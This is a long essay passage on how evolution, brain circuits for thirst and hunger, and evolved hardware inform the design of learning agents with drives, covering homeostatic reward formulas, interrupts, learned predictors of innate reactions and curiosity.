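Computer-controlled evolution can show what selection produces when nothing rewards tidy construction. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a real chip (*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, 1997). The chip was a grid of small cells, and software could set what each cell did and which of its neighbours it took input from. Thompson wanted a circuit that would hold its output at five volts for one tone and at zero for another, using tones of about 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second.

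He allowed 100 cells, no clock and no outside components that could help with timing. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible under these limits.

1. A computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, each of which was a complete setting for the 100 cells.
2. It loaded each setting onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the setting by the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones.
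3. It kept the best setting unchanged and made 49 new ones by recombining settings, favouring those with higher scores, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.
4. It repeated the last two steps for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The best of the original random circuits produced a constant five volts. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit told the tones apart with no visible error.

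Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by freezing them at constant values and checking whether performance fell. He could freeze all but 32 without harm. Some of those 32 had no wired path to the output. For most of these, freezing caused slight faults, such as stray pulses or a small delay. Freezing one of them severely damaged performance, although no other cell used its output; two working connections did run across it. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields, neither of which an ordinary designer would rely on. Later analysis found that these cells lay on or beside signal paths where tiny delays were critical.

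The circuit was also tuned to the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree range of temperatures the laboratory had reached during the experiment. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb, the output for the higher tone kept dropping briefly to zero. When he opened the windows on a cool evening and the chip fell to 23.5°C, the output for the lower tone kept jumping to five volts. He also loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

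Thompson was not surprised that the circuit lacked separate modules, because his way of encoding circuits did not favour them. Human designers divide a system into parts and limit how the parts interact so that they can understand it. Selection works without understanding, so it can keep any interaction that raises the circuit's score.

This passes half of the test. Selection for performance alone, on a single piece of hardware, does lead one to expect parts that depend on each other in strange ways. The other half requires changing the hardware. Thompson planned to score each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit could not succeed by exploiting one chip's quirks. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) reported variation between chips in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*. They loaded one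 simple oscillator of their own design onto four modern chips of the same model in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 million cycles a second, a spread of about 6 per cent.

Animal evolution is closer to Thompson's plan than to his experiment. A genome helps build a new brain in every animal that inherits it, from different cells and with different food, temperatures and injuries. An arrangement that worked only because of one mouse's exact brain layout would fail in that mouse's offspring. The overlaps that researchers find in mouse after mouse have therefore survived a kind of selection that Thompson's circuit never faced. They are unlikely to be as fragile as his circuit, though they may still be useless.

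Later analysis found that even that circuit had three parts, of a sort. One began to oscillate after each pulse of the tone, in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and the other two turned that difference into a steady output. Nobody fully explained how the chip tracked the pulse's length, and simulations did not reproduce it. So someone could know most of what the parts did and still be unable to rebuild one of them in a different material. An engineer copying a brain could have the same problem.

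In mice, one small group of cells can switch on the thirst signal across much of the brain. This signal looks much less entangled than what evolution could have produced without pressure for a tidy design.

### Why expensive wiring favours separation

Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so living brains are under some pressure to limit their wiring. Simulations suggest that this pressure tends to separate the connections used for different jobs, although people sometimes offer it as a reason why brains use the same tissue for several jobs.

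Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested this in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013). They evolved small artificial neural networks to look at an eight-pixel "retina" and report whether certain patterns were present on both its left and right halves. In one set of runs, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured networks with cheaper connections. To compare the results, the researchers used a standard measure of modularity, which in simplified form is

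*Q = (share of connections that fall inside groups) − (share expected by chance)*

for the best available division of the network into groups. Networks that paid for their connections scored about twice as high on this measure. Many had split into one group for the left half and another for the right, joined only near the output. They also adapted faster when the researchers changed the task.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had already found another way to evolve modularity, without a penalty for wiring. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), they evolved circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs. One goal was to output "yes" when exactly one of the first two inputs was on *and* exactly one of the last two was on. The other goal replaced "and" with "or". When the goal stayed fixed, the circuits that evolved were compact but non-modular. When the goal switched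 every 20 generations, the circuits developed a separate part for each pair of inputs and a third part that combined the results. A few changes to the combining part were then enough to meet the new goal. This depended on the two goals sharing the same subproblems.

Animals' needs vary in a somewhat similar way. Over many generations, a species may move to a drier place or change its diet, and so have to seek different things, but it still has to learn where things are and which events follow which. If the result carries over to animals, such changes should favour a learning system that stays much the same while the drives change. Byrnes proposes that kind of division, though neither simulation included anything resembling a drive.

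Saving wire favours separation, so the brain's need to save energy doesn't by itself explain why learning and motivation overlap, and it makes the long connections harder to explain. The fibres from a monkey's amygdala to nearly every stage of its visual cortex take a lot of energy to grow and maintain, and a species with no use for them would gain by losing them. Their survival is some evidence that they do something, but not strong evidence, because evolution can remove a useless fibre only if some mutation removes it without damaging anything else. The simulated networks were also tiny, and their task divided neatly into separate parts. If the brain's task does not divide so neatly, cutting connections would save energy but make behaviour worse.

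Cost better explains two more specific features, one of which is chemical broadcast. A brain could signal to a million cells that the body is short of water by running a fibre to each one, or by releasing a chemical that drifts past them all. The chemical is slow and imprecise, but it needs far less wiring, and thirst changes slowly anyway. This may help to explain why so many signals about the body's needs are hormones and neuropeptides. It doesn't explain why so many cells respond, because a cell responds only if it makes the right receptor. Receptors take extra resources to make, and saving wiring doesn't explain why so many cells make them.

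Software can easily send one number to a million units or to six chosen ones, so the brain's use of a chemical to carry the message looks like an answer to a limit that machines don't have. This doesn't tell us whether the message itself has to reach so many places.

The other feature is the reuse of individual cells, which should be most common where cells are scarce. The fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons in its brain compared with roughly 70 million in a mouse's, may be an example. Orozco Ramirez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors*, kept flies without water for 16 hours, then offered them water under a mesh that let them sense the moisture but not drink. Mutants without the receptor for the signalling molecule neuropeptide F gathered at the covered water less than normal flies did, but went to open water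 as usual.

About 100 neurons carry the receptor in the fly line the researchers used. Activating these neurons made flies seek water when they were not thirsty and made hungry flies choose water over sugar. Orozco Ramirez and colleagues traced the receptor's effect on water-seeking to a single neuron, L1-l, which is more active in thirsty flies. Earlier work had linked L1-l to the control of dopamine neurons that help form long-term memories.

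L1-l is the closest example so far of one cell that serves both motivation and learning. If a shortage of cells explains the overlap, larger brains should use separate cells for the two functions. The mouse's lateral hypothalamus loosely fits that prediction, since seeking food and eating it depend on partly separate cells there, but nobody has compared the same pair of functions in both animals. L1-l may instead have only one function. A signal meaning "water matters now" could both guide the search and mark what is worth remembering, in which case a larger brain would gain nothing by using two cells to send it.

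### What a small genome can specify

The genome's limited capacity, already given as a reason why animals have innate detectors, could also be a reason for the overlap if a short set of instructions can produce only coarse wiring. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, gives the numbers in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019).

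The human genome has about 3 billion letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries 2 bits, and the total is about 6 × 10⁹ bits. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and, on Zador's conservative figure, 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes

*log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits,*

so a full list of targets would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Even if the genome did nothing but describe wiring, it would be too small by a factor of about 600,000.

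The genome must instead encode general rules, such as "cells of this type send fibres to cells of that type". Under such rules, sending a signal everywhere is easier than making exceptions, so the brain might well send thirst signals to some regions that have no use for them. The genome's limited capacity could therefore explain part of the *breadth* of the overlap between needs and learned responses. It does much less to explain why they overlap at all, because "hunger cells send nothing to the cortex" is also a short rule.

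The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Naming each connection's target takes just over 8 bits, so a complete list would need about 58,000 bits, and the genome holds around 200 million. If learning and need overlap only because genomes can't specify finer wiring, they should be separate in the worm.

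The overlap appears to persist in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has no shortage of genetic information. A worm that encounters salt while starving will later avoid salt, though salt normally attracts it. *The insulin/PI 3-kinase pathway regulates salt chemotaxis learning in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Tomioka et al., 2006) showed that this learning depends on insulin-like signals acting in a neuron that senses salt. Such signals also regulate the worm's use of fat. The overlap in the worm therefore counts against a shortage of genetic information as a full explanation. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the worm has only 302 neurons and is under much heavier pressure than a mouse to reuse them.

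### Losing the hunger neurons early or late

Development also affects which parts an animal can do without. The clearest example is the AgRP neurons, whose activity falls when a hungry mouse sees food. Luquet and colleagues (2005), in *NPY/AgRP neurons are essential for feeding in adult mice*, wanted to kill only these cells, at a chosen age. Mouse cells are normally resistant to diphtheria toxin because they lack the human form of its receptor. The researchers altered mice so that only AgRP neurons carried the human form, then injected the toxin, which killed those neurons.

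Mice that lost the cells soon after birth grew up eating almost normally, but those that lost them as adults rapidly starved.

Luquet and colleagues suggest that a young brain can develop another way to keep the animal eating if it loses its hunger system, while an adult brain cannot do so quickly enough. This is a better explanation than a spare hunger system, because an adult mouse with a spare ready to take over would not starve.

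Newborn mice also have more time to adjust. They live on milk for their first weeks, and their AgRP neurons are still growing connections to other parts of the brain, so the cells probably don't yet function as they do in adults when the toxin kills them.

The starvation of the adults doesn't show that hunger resides only in AgRP neurons. These neurons inhibit other cells, and suddenly killing them lets those cells become overactive. In *Loss of GABAergic signaling by AgRP neurons to the parabrachial nucleus leads to starvation* (2009), Wu, Boyle and Palmiter gave adult mice a drug that partly replaced the lost inhibition, and the mice kept eating while their AgRP neurons died. The drug worked even when delivered only to the parabrachial nucleus, a brainstem relay for taste and gut signals. Some of the starvation therefore seems to come from an uncontrolled signal to stop eating, as well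 as from the loss of a signal to eat.

These experiments do show that a mouse can feed itself without AgRP neurons if it loses them early enough, so the neurons are not inherently necessary for mice, let alone for machines. Matching food intake to the body's needs may still be necessary, and the surviving mice presumably do it another way. Eating normally in a cage with plenty of chow is also an easy test, and it doesn't show whether these mice learn as well as others when food is scarce or its location keeps changing. An engineer would want to know that before omitting the hunger signal's link to learning.

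When a damage experiment shows that a part is essential, the reason may be that everything else developed around it. Removing the part from an adult is then disastrous, although an animal or machine built without it from the start might manage well. Similarly, plenty of old software contains components that engineers wouldn't choose today but are afraid to delete because other code depends on them.

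### Flies, birds and mammals

If unrelated animals evolve the same solution to the same problem, the solution probably owes more to the problem than to the accidents of one family's history. Jacob gives the example of octopuses and vertebrates, which both evolved eyes with lenses. The eyes work in almost exactly the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a vertebrate. The direction of the cells therefore appears to be optional, while the shared lens suggests that seeing detailed shapes requires some way to form an image. It need not be a lens, since Jacob adds that other animals use pinholes or bundles of tubes.

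Flies have two smell pathways, one to the mushroom body for learning and one to the lateral horn for largely innate responses. These might provide similar evidence. If flies and mammals evolved their paired pathways independently, that would strongly suggest that animals that learn need both.

Finding such a pair of pathways in two lineages is stronger evidence against accident if each lineage evolved it independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a lineage has a one-in-ten chance of ending up with the pair by accident. The chance of two lineages both doing so independently is one in a hundred. But if both inherited the pair from a common ancestor, the accident only had to happen once, and the chance of that is still one in ten.

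Byrnes writes that there "seems to be a homology" between the mushroom body and the cortex, meaning that both descend from the same ancestral structure. Tomer and colleagues (2010) found support for this in a marine worm, whose developing mushroom bodies switch on a set of genes similar to that in the developing vertebrate cortex. If Byrnes is right, flies and mammals are largely one piece of evidence for his principle rather than two. The fly would still be some evidence that both routes are very old, but not that both are necessary.

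The chemistry of drives points to shared ancestry too. According to Orozco Ramirez and colleagues, neuropeptide F, which promotes water-seeking in flies, is the fly version of neuropeptide Y. In mammals, AgRP neurons release neuropeptide Y, which promotes eating. A common ancestor must have had some form of this molecule, but its descendants may have since put it to new uses, so a shared molecule does not prove that the surrounding circuits are shared.

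Hormonal control may be older still. The hypothalamus probably descends from a patch of chemical-sensing cells at one end of a very early animal. These cells released hormones that set the animal's general state, while nerve cells around an opening at the other end controlled the contractions that drew in or expelled water. On this partly hypothetical account, needs influenced action through drifting chemicals before anything like a brain existed. Every animal with a brain would have inherited that method, so its presence in all of them is weak evidence that they need it.

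The pair of pathways has persisted for 700 million years, which is still some evidence that it is useful, because either lineage could have lost it if it were useless and a burden. But the mice that starved as adults suggest that it may also have persisted because so much else had come to depend on it that it was hard to lose.

The two fly pathways also communicate. *Communication from Learned to Innate Olfactory Processing Centers Is Required for Memory Retrieval in Drosophila* (Dolan et al., 2018) shows that some neurons in the lateral horn receive signals from the mushroom body, and that flies need these neurons to act on certain learned associations between smells and outcomes. Learned information therefore feeds into a centre for innate responses, as it does in Byrnes's model of mammals. But if flies and mammals inherited the two pathways from a common ancestor, they may also have inherited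 some of the communication between the pathways.

Birds provide better evidence of independent evolution, though it concerns a different feature. Parrots and crows can solve problems that defeat most mammals, yet their forebrains lack a layered cortex like a mammal's. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., 2025) compared developing chicks, geckos and mice. Birds and mammals have forebrain circuits that process sights and sounds through similar stages, but the neurons at corresponding stages form at different times and in different places in the embryo. The researchers concluded that these circuits evolved separately in the two groups.

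*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. The excitatory neurons of the hippocampal region are also similar across the groups, but those in other parts of the forebrain have diverged. So evolution seems to have built similar advanced circuits from both shared and altered cell types.

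Most of the learning regions Byrnes has in mind are in the telencephalon, a large division of the forebrain. He reports that it makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 79 per cent in chimpanzees and 77 per cent in certain parrots, but 51 per cent in chickens, 45 per cent in crocodiles and 22 per cent in frogs. Parrots and apes evolved their high percentages from much smaller-brained ancestors. This suggests, as Byrnes argues, that flexible behaviour benefits from a lot of learning tissue.

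It is much weaker evidence about the overlap between that tissue and the drives. The common ancestor of birds and mammals already had a hypothalamus that exchanged signals with its forebrain, and both lines kept it. Birds and mammals enlarged their learning systems separately, but neither started over with the drives isolated from learning. No vertebrate has evolved that arrangement, so engineers may have to build it to test it.

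### Two ways to get it wrong

An overlap may have a function that no one has found, and a plausible use doesn't prove that the overlap exists for that purpose. The backward-facing cells of the vertebrate eye are a useful warning against both mistakes. Light has to pass through layers of nerve tissue to reach them, and the nerve fibres leave through a hole that creates a blind spot. In *Review of Marcus’ ‘Kluge’*, the anthropologist Greg Downey puts the backward retina first among his examples of clumsy anatomy and recommends the idea of the kludge to counter the habit of seeing purposeful design everywhere.

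Franze and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, found that long cells running through the retina carry light to the light-sensitive cells with little scattering. The tissue in front is therefore less of an obstacle than it had seemed, and people who called the arrangement purely a defect did so partly because they didn't know this. But it would be just as hasty to conclude that vertebrate retinas face backwards *in order to* use these light guides, which may only reduce a problem that the octopus never had.

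The same mistakes are easy to make about the amygdala's fibres to the visual cortex. One is to invent a use for them without evidence, perhaps that they help a monkey spot a snake in long grass. The other is to call them leftovers because nobody has shown what a monkey would lose without them. Researchers could get better evidence by silencing these fibres while leaving the amygdala's other connections intact, then measuring what the monkey can no longer see, learn or choose. The age at which the silencing begins would also matter, since a monkey that had never had the use of these fibres might have developed another way to do the same things.

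## Deriving what any learner with drives must have

Damaging part of an animal's brain can show what the animal loses, but not whether a differently built machine would lose the same ability. Another approach is to work out what the task requires of any agent. Suppose an agent uses up food and water, can do only one thing at a time, and doesn't know at first where to find either. Some links between its needs and its learning follow from that description alone, whatever the agent is made of. Others seem to follow only from a choice the designer has already made.

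### Rewards that change with need

AlphaZero receives a reward of plus one for a win, however many games it has already won. The reward for drinking water can't be fixed in this way, because the tenth glass is worth much less than the first.

Homeostasis is the process of keeping the body's internal conditions within narrow limits, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it to define reward. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as water, glucose and temperature, each with a set point, its ideal level. If *d₁* is the distance of water from its set point, *d₂* the distance of food from its own, and so on, then

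*D = (d₁ⁿ + d₂ⁿ + …)^(1/m)*

The constants *n* and *m* control how steeply *D* rises as the needs grow. Keramati and Gutkin call *D* the drive, although it measures all the body's needs together and not one motive such as hunger. Reward is the fall in *D*:

*reward = D before − D after*

Take *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, and let the agent remove a water deficit of 3.

| Food deficit | *D* before drinking | *D* after drinking | Reward |
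|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | √(3⁴) = 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 4 | √(3⁴ + 4⁴) ≈ 18.36 | √(4⁴) = 16 | about 2.36 |

The same water earns about a quarter as much reward when the agent is badly short of food. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, where hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus. The formula also makes the agent cautious. If it needs four units of water and no food, *D* is 16. Getting two units for certain earns a reward of 12, while a coin toss between four units and nothing earns 8 on average.

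Much of this depends on the constants, which Keramati and Gutkin chose to fit the behaviour of animals. If *m* is 1, removing the water deficit gives a reward of 81 whether or not the agent is hungry. A hungry agent would still go for the food first, since removing a food deficit of 4 gives 256. So an engineer doesn't have to let one need reduce the value of satisfying another. In every version, though, calculating the reward requires a reading of the internal state.

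Needs can also affect each other. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a fever, which takes body temperature away from its set point but helps to fight an infection. A controller that regulated only temperature would resist the fever. An agent whose reward covers both temperature and infection can learn to tolerate it, because this reduces the total deviation over the illness. A learner with several needs therefore has to weigh them together, though a sum in the reward function would be enough.

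### Why later rewards must count for less

Suppose two agents both start with *D* at 9 and finish at 0. The first drinks immediately, so its drive runs 9, 0, 0, 0 and its rewards are 9, 0 and 0. The second wanders into the desert before drinking, so its drive runs 9, 16, 4, 0 and its rewards are −7, 12 and 4. Both sets of rewards add up to 9, so nearly dying of thirst doesn't lower the second agent's total.

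When the rewards along any path are added up, each intermediate drive appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is the starting *D* minus the final *D*.

Discounting solves the problem by making later rewards count for less. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the prompt agent still earns 9, but the wanderer earns −7 + 10.8 + 3.24 = 7.04. Keramati and Gutkin prove the general result for paths that end at the set point. If *γ* is the discount factor, here 0.9, then

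*total discounted reward = starting D − (1 − γ) × total discounted D along the way*

As long as *γ* is below 1, the path with the most reward is also the path with the least deviation. When *γ* equals 1, the last term disappears and the total reward no longer depends on the path taken.

Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on defining reward as the *fall* in drive. An engineer could instead penalize the agent for its drive at every step. The wanderer's total penalty would then be 16 + 4 = 20 and the prompt agent's would be zero, with no discounting. Yoshida and colleagues describe a version of this from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target, in which the controller minimizes the drive itself. So an agent with needs has to take account of its drive along the way as well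 as at the end, and discounting is one way to make it do so.

### Needs that lie ahead

If reward had to wait for *D* to fall, it would come late, because food does little for the body until the animal has digested it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate what a mouthful will do for the body, and that the reward comes from this estimate. They support this with an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. Then the green key stopped working and a yellow one delivered water instead, either to the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Only the animals that received it by mouth took up the yellow key, so reward seems to have depended on sensing the water. But the animals stopped after the same total amount however McFarland divided the water between the two routes, so satiation seems to have depended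 on the water itself.

The estimate can be wrong. Saccharin tastes as if it contains energy, so an animal will work for it even though its body can't use it. The hunger neurons that quieten at the sight of peanut butter might encode such an estimate, although in Keramati and Gutkin's model only the food's actual effect changes the internal state. A robot has little use for such an estimate if its battery gauge rises as soon as it plugs in, but might need one if it runs on fuel that is slow to process.

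Animals sometimes have to act before a need arises. Ethanol lowers body temperature, and Mansfield and Cunningham (1980) gave rats daily injections of it after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was large on the first day and disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up at the cue reduced its total deviation from normal temperature over the next day.

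This result counts against a simple design in which the agent stores one value for each action and multiplies it by the present need. When the cue appeared, the rats' temperature was still normal, so their present need was zero. Keramati and Gutkin make this objection to incentive salience theory, which adjusts stored values in this way. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends their framework to explain how the brain might adjust learned values to the body's state.

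Whatever the brain does, a learner with drives has to receive its internal state as an input, as well as rewards that depend on that state. An agent that will run out of water in an hour and is an hour's walk from the river should set off now, but it can't work that out from a reward it hasn't had yet.

### Matching what is needed to what is there

Once the internal state reaches the learner, the learner has to combine it with what it perceives. Adding the two is not enough when, for example, the agent may be either thirsty or hungry and may find either water or food.

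| | Water | Food |
|---|---|---|
| **Thirsty** | Approach | Leave it |
| **Hungry** | Leave it | Approach |

A learner could give each signal a weight: *T* for thirst, *H* for hunger, *W* for water and *F* for food. It would add the weight for its need to the weight for the object, and approach the object if the total is above a threshold *θ*.

1. To approach the right things, it needs *T + W > θ* and *H + F > θ*. Adding these gives *T + H + W + F > 2θ*.
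2. To leave the wrong things, it needs *T + F ≤ θ* and *H + W ≤ θ*. Adding these gives *T + H + W + F ≤ 2θ*.
3. The same four weights can't add up to more than *2θ* and also to no more than *2θ*.

No set of weights works, however long the learner trains. Putting both objects in front of the agent doesn't help, because thirst adds the same *T* to the scores for water and food. The agent therefore prefers the same object whatever it needs.

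One extra unit solves the problem if it is active only when the agent is hungry *and* food is present. For example, let *T* and *W* be 0, *H* and *F* be −1, the threshold be −0.5, and the new unit add 2. Both matching pairs then score 0 and both mismatched pairs score −1. An engineer could instead keep separate sets of values for thirst and hunger, with a switch between them, but this still combines hunger and food because the switch makes the response to food depend on hunger.

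Brains have many neurons that could do this job. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) report in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* that single neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to mixtures of several aspects of a task, which is called mixed selectivity. The matching problem requires a mixture that is more than a sum, because a neuron that only added thirst to the sight of water would not help the learner solve it.

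Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, followed such neurons while two macaques learned a rule with the same form as the matching problem. The monkeys saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square brought a reward, as did green followed by a diamond, but the other two pairings did not. The researchers recorded 376 neurons during training, and at first they could decode the colour, the shape, the combination that predicted the reward, and even the width of the shape, which predicted nothing. The signals for colour, shape and width weakened with training, while the signal for the combination persisted.

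Artificial networks that learned the task under a penalty for activity also developed units tuned mainly to the combination. So the task seems to require the combination, whereas mixing everything may be a useful starting point. The comparison with needs is indirect, because colour stood in for need and the monkeys only had to keep their gaze steady.

All this mixing takes place within the learner. The gauges and the reward function can remain separate components, with the reward function sending a single number. In the thirst experiment, some neurons responded differently to an odour depending on whether the mouse was thirsty. Any agent that could solve the matching problem would contain something similar, so those neurons are not evidence that learning is entangled with the *source* of thirst or reward. But the proof only requires the mixing to happen in at least one place, and doesn't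 explain why thirst would reach all 34 of the regions in that experiment.

### Interrupting a plan

An agent with several needs must also decide when to stop what it is doing. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967), Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, considered the simplest arrangement, a queue in which each new need waits for the current job to finish. He thought this would work if the needs took up only a small part of the agent's time and each one arose well before it became critical. It fails when a need is too urgent to wait, as when a pedestrian writing a text message has to avoid an oncoming bus.

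Simon concluded that an agent in an unpredictable world needs a process that keeps checking for urgent conditions while the main work continues, and that can set that work aside. For needs such as hunger and thirst, he suggested a level that rises with time since the last meal or drink and interrupts the main work when it passes a threshold. The level should usually rise faster for whatever the body stores less of.

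Simon also pointed out that hunger has to start early enough to cover the expected search for food. The agent has to learn how long a search will take. Suppose a robot uses 1 per cent of its charge per minute. Thirty minutes from its dock, it has to turn back with at least 30 per cent left, but five minutes away it can work until 5 per cent. A fixed threshold of 20 per cent would strand it at the longer distance and send it back too early at the shorter one. An interrupt can work without any information from the learner, but it works much better with a forecast of the journey home.

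Simon assumed that thinking is mostly serial, with only a few things going on at a time. Computers can plan for many goals simultaneously, which weakens his argument, but a robot still can't drive in two directions at once. An engineer could also do without a separate interrupt by having the robot choose its best action afresh every tenth of a second. The robot would still be constantly checking for urgent needs, and Simon allowed for a single processor that switches rapidly between checking and working. An agent that faces deadlines therefore needs this checking, but it doesn't need a separate interrupt.

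Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, connect emotions with this kind of disturbance. They argue that the real or imagined violation of one motive can disturb processes that belong to another. Whether it follows that robots will have emotions depends on what counts as an emotion. Simon distinguished the change of goals from the bodily arousal and feelings that go with it in people, and his argument from deadlines covers only the change of goals.

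Imagined threats make the engineer's job harder because no sensor detects them. Learned threats pose a similar problem. Simon's example is a trained soldier who hears an approaching aircraft and starts an elaborate series of actions, although no innate list of alarming sounds includes aircraft engines.

### How a fixed rule responds to learned things

Byrnes's learned predictors of innate reactions let learned concepts trigger reactions that the genome couldn't connect to them directly. He needed several attempts to find a mechanism that satisfied him. In *Inner alignment in the brain*, an earlier essay, he proposed that the cortex is rewarded for starting a reaction before the midbrain calls for it, but he later added a note saying this was wrong. The essay's example, fear of spiders, also fits the newer account.

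1. A midbrain circuit detects a small black scuttling shape and makes the heart race.
2. The predictor for a racing heart receives signals from cortical neurons, some of which represent spiders and others the cellar where the spider appeared.
3. If its forecast was too low, it raises the weights of the neurons that were active. If the forecast was too high, it lowers them.
4. Eventually the neurons for "spider" are enough to produce the forecast, even if the person only hears that there is one in the bath.
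5. The Steering Subsystem may then start the reaction or may ignore the forecast.

The predictor learns to separate spiders from cellars by correcting its errors. Suppose the weights for "spider" and "cellar" both start at 0, the reaction counts as 1, and each correction is half the error. A spider in the cellar produces an error of 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. On the next visit the cellar is empty. The predictor forecasts 0.5 but no reaction follows, so the weight for "cellar" falls to 0.25. Then a spider turns up in the garden, and the weight for "spider" rises to 0.75. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on this exact rule, since any similar rule would separate the two in much the same way.

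If a forecast triggers a reaction, and that reaction counts as proof of the forecast, a false fear could keep confirming itself. The Steering Subsystem therefore needs some independent evidence, such as its own sensory input, and must be able to override the forecast. This may be part of how people get over a fear of spiders after many calm encounters.

Ordinary reinforcement learning already uses one predictor of this general type, the value function. It is a learned forecast of future reward, and it lets an agent avoid a plan because of where the plan leads. Byrnes's account includes a similar forecast, along with many others for particular reactions. The extra forecasts are useful when the reward rule has to distinguish between situations that are equally good or bad overall. In Byrnes's theory of laughter, which Marblestone describes in Asterisk, innate circuits trigger laughter when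 there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as in tickling. In adults, learned forecasts of danger and safety could apply the same rule to a joke that is nearly an insult. A single forecast of overall reward would not represent danger and safety separately.

There is some evidence that brains use many teaching signals and can base rewards on learned content. Marblestone notes that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body. A young songbird's dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the bird's memory of an older bird's song, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. These error signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a mate. Neither example shows that mammals have the predictors Byrnes describes.

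Marblestone writes that a brain-like AGI would need something like these predictors if its steering system is to use learned concepts. He argues from the structure of the problem and doesn't report an experiment. An engineer could instead inspect the trained network, as with the robot and the approaching vehicles, and use labelled pictures to find the pattern of activity that goes with spiders. This usually means training a small program to predict the label from the activity. That program is also a learned predictor, but it is trained on the engineer's labels instead of a racing heart, and it may need training only once.

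Labelling once may not be enough if the network keeps learning. The engineer could keep supplying labels, or let fixed detectors supply them automatically, which would bring her design close to Byrnes's. A frozen classifier would remove the need for extra predictors, but only for things it already recognised. Neither the classifier nor her original labels would cover a concept the agent formed later.

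So whether a design needs these predictors depends on what its drives are about. A drive to keep a battery charged needs no predictor beyond the ordinary value function, but a drive to be kind to people probably needs a way to connect a fixed rule to what the agent learns about people.

### Curiosity at the start

An agent that earns reward only by satisfying its needs has little reason to explore when they are all satisfied. At the set point, the drive *D* is zero, so any change in the internal state increases it and is punishing. The agent may learn to stay still, and then not know where else to look when its usual food runs out.

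A needy agent can also struggle to begin. If the first meal lies behind ten correct choices between two doors, random choices will find it about once in 1,024 attempts, and every failure earns the same. A curiosity drive gives the agent something to learn from before then, because it can earn reward for reaching rooms it hasn't seen or events it can't yet predict:

*reward = fall in D + c × surprise*

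Here *c* sets the weight given to curiosity. Yoshida and colleagues regard curiosity rewards as a complement to homeostatic ones. As an agent learns to predict its surroundings well, *c* can fall to zero. But if the surroundings keep changing, switching off curiosity may leave the agent with outdated knowledge and no reason to replace it.

The agent needs informative early experience, and a curiosity drive is only one way to get it. An engineer could also train the agent on recordings of other agents or show it how to open the doors. Yoshida and colleagues point to planning methods such as R-max, which treats anything unexplored as if it held the largest possible reward. They expect these methods to need changes, because an agent that has just found water must keep using it while it searches for food, and the value of each depends on the agent's current state.

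A learner also has to survive its own exploration. Keramati and Gutkin simulated 100,000 agents, each starting 30 units from its set point, and none strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 steps. But each action changed the internal state by only one unit, so the agents could learn from small mistakes. Where one wrong step is fatal, as at the edge of a cliff, a curious agent needs some protection that works before it has learned anything.

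### The smallest set of signals

A separated design could meet all these demands with a short list of signals.

| Signal | Sent from → to | When an engineer could leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward function → learner | When the agent can plan directly from a known cost |
| Internal state | Gauges → reward function and learner | When the agent's needs never change |
| Fixed detection of things that matter | Sensors → reward function | When gauges cover everything the drives concern |
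| Interrupt | Monitor → control of action | When the agent reconsiders its actions often enough |
| Forecasts of innate reactions | Learner → reward function | When no drive concerns a learned concept |
| Corrections to those forecasts | Reward function → learner | When no drive concerns a learned concept, or the concepts have stopped changing |
| Surprise | Learner → reward function | After early learning, or when the designer supplies the experience |

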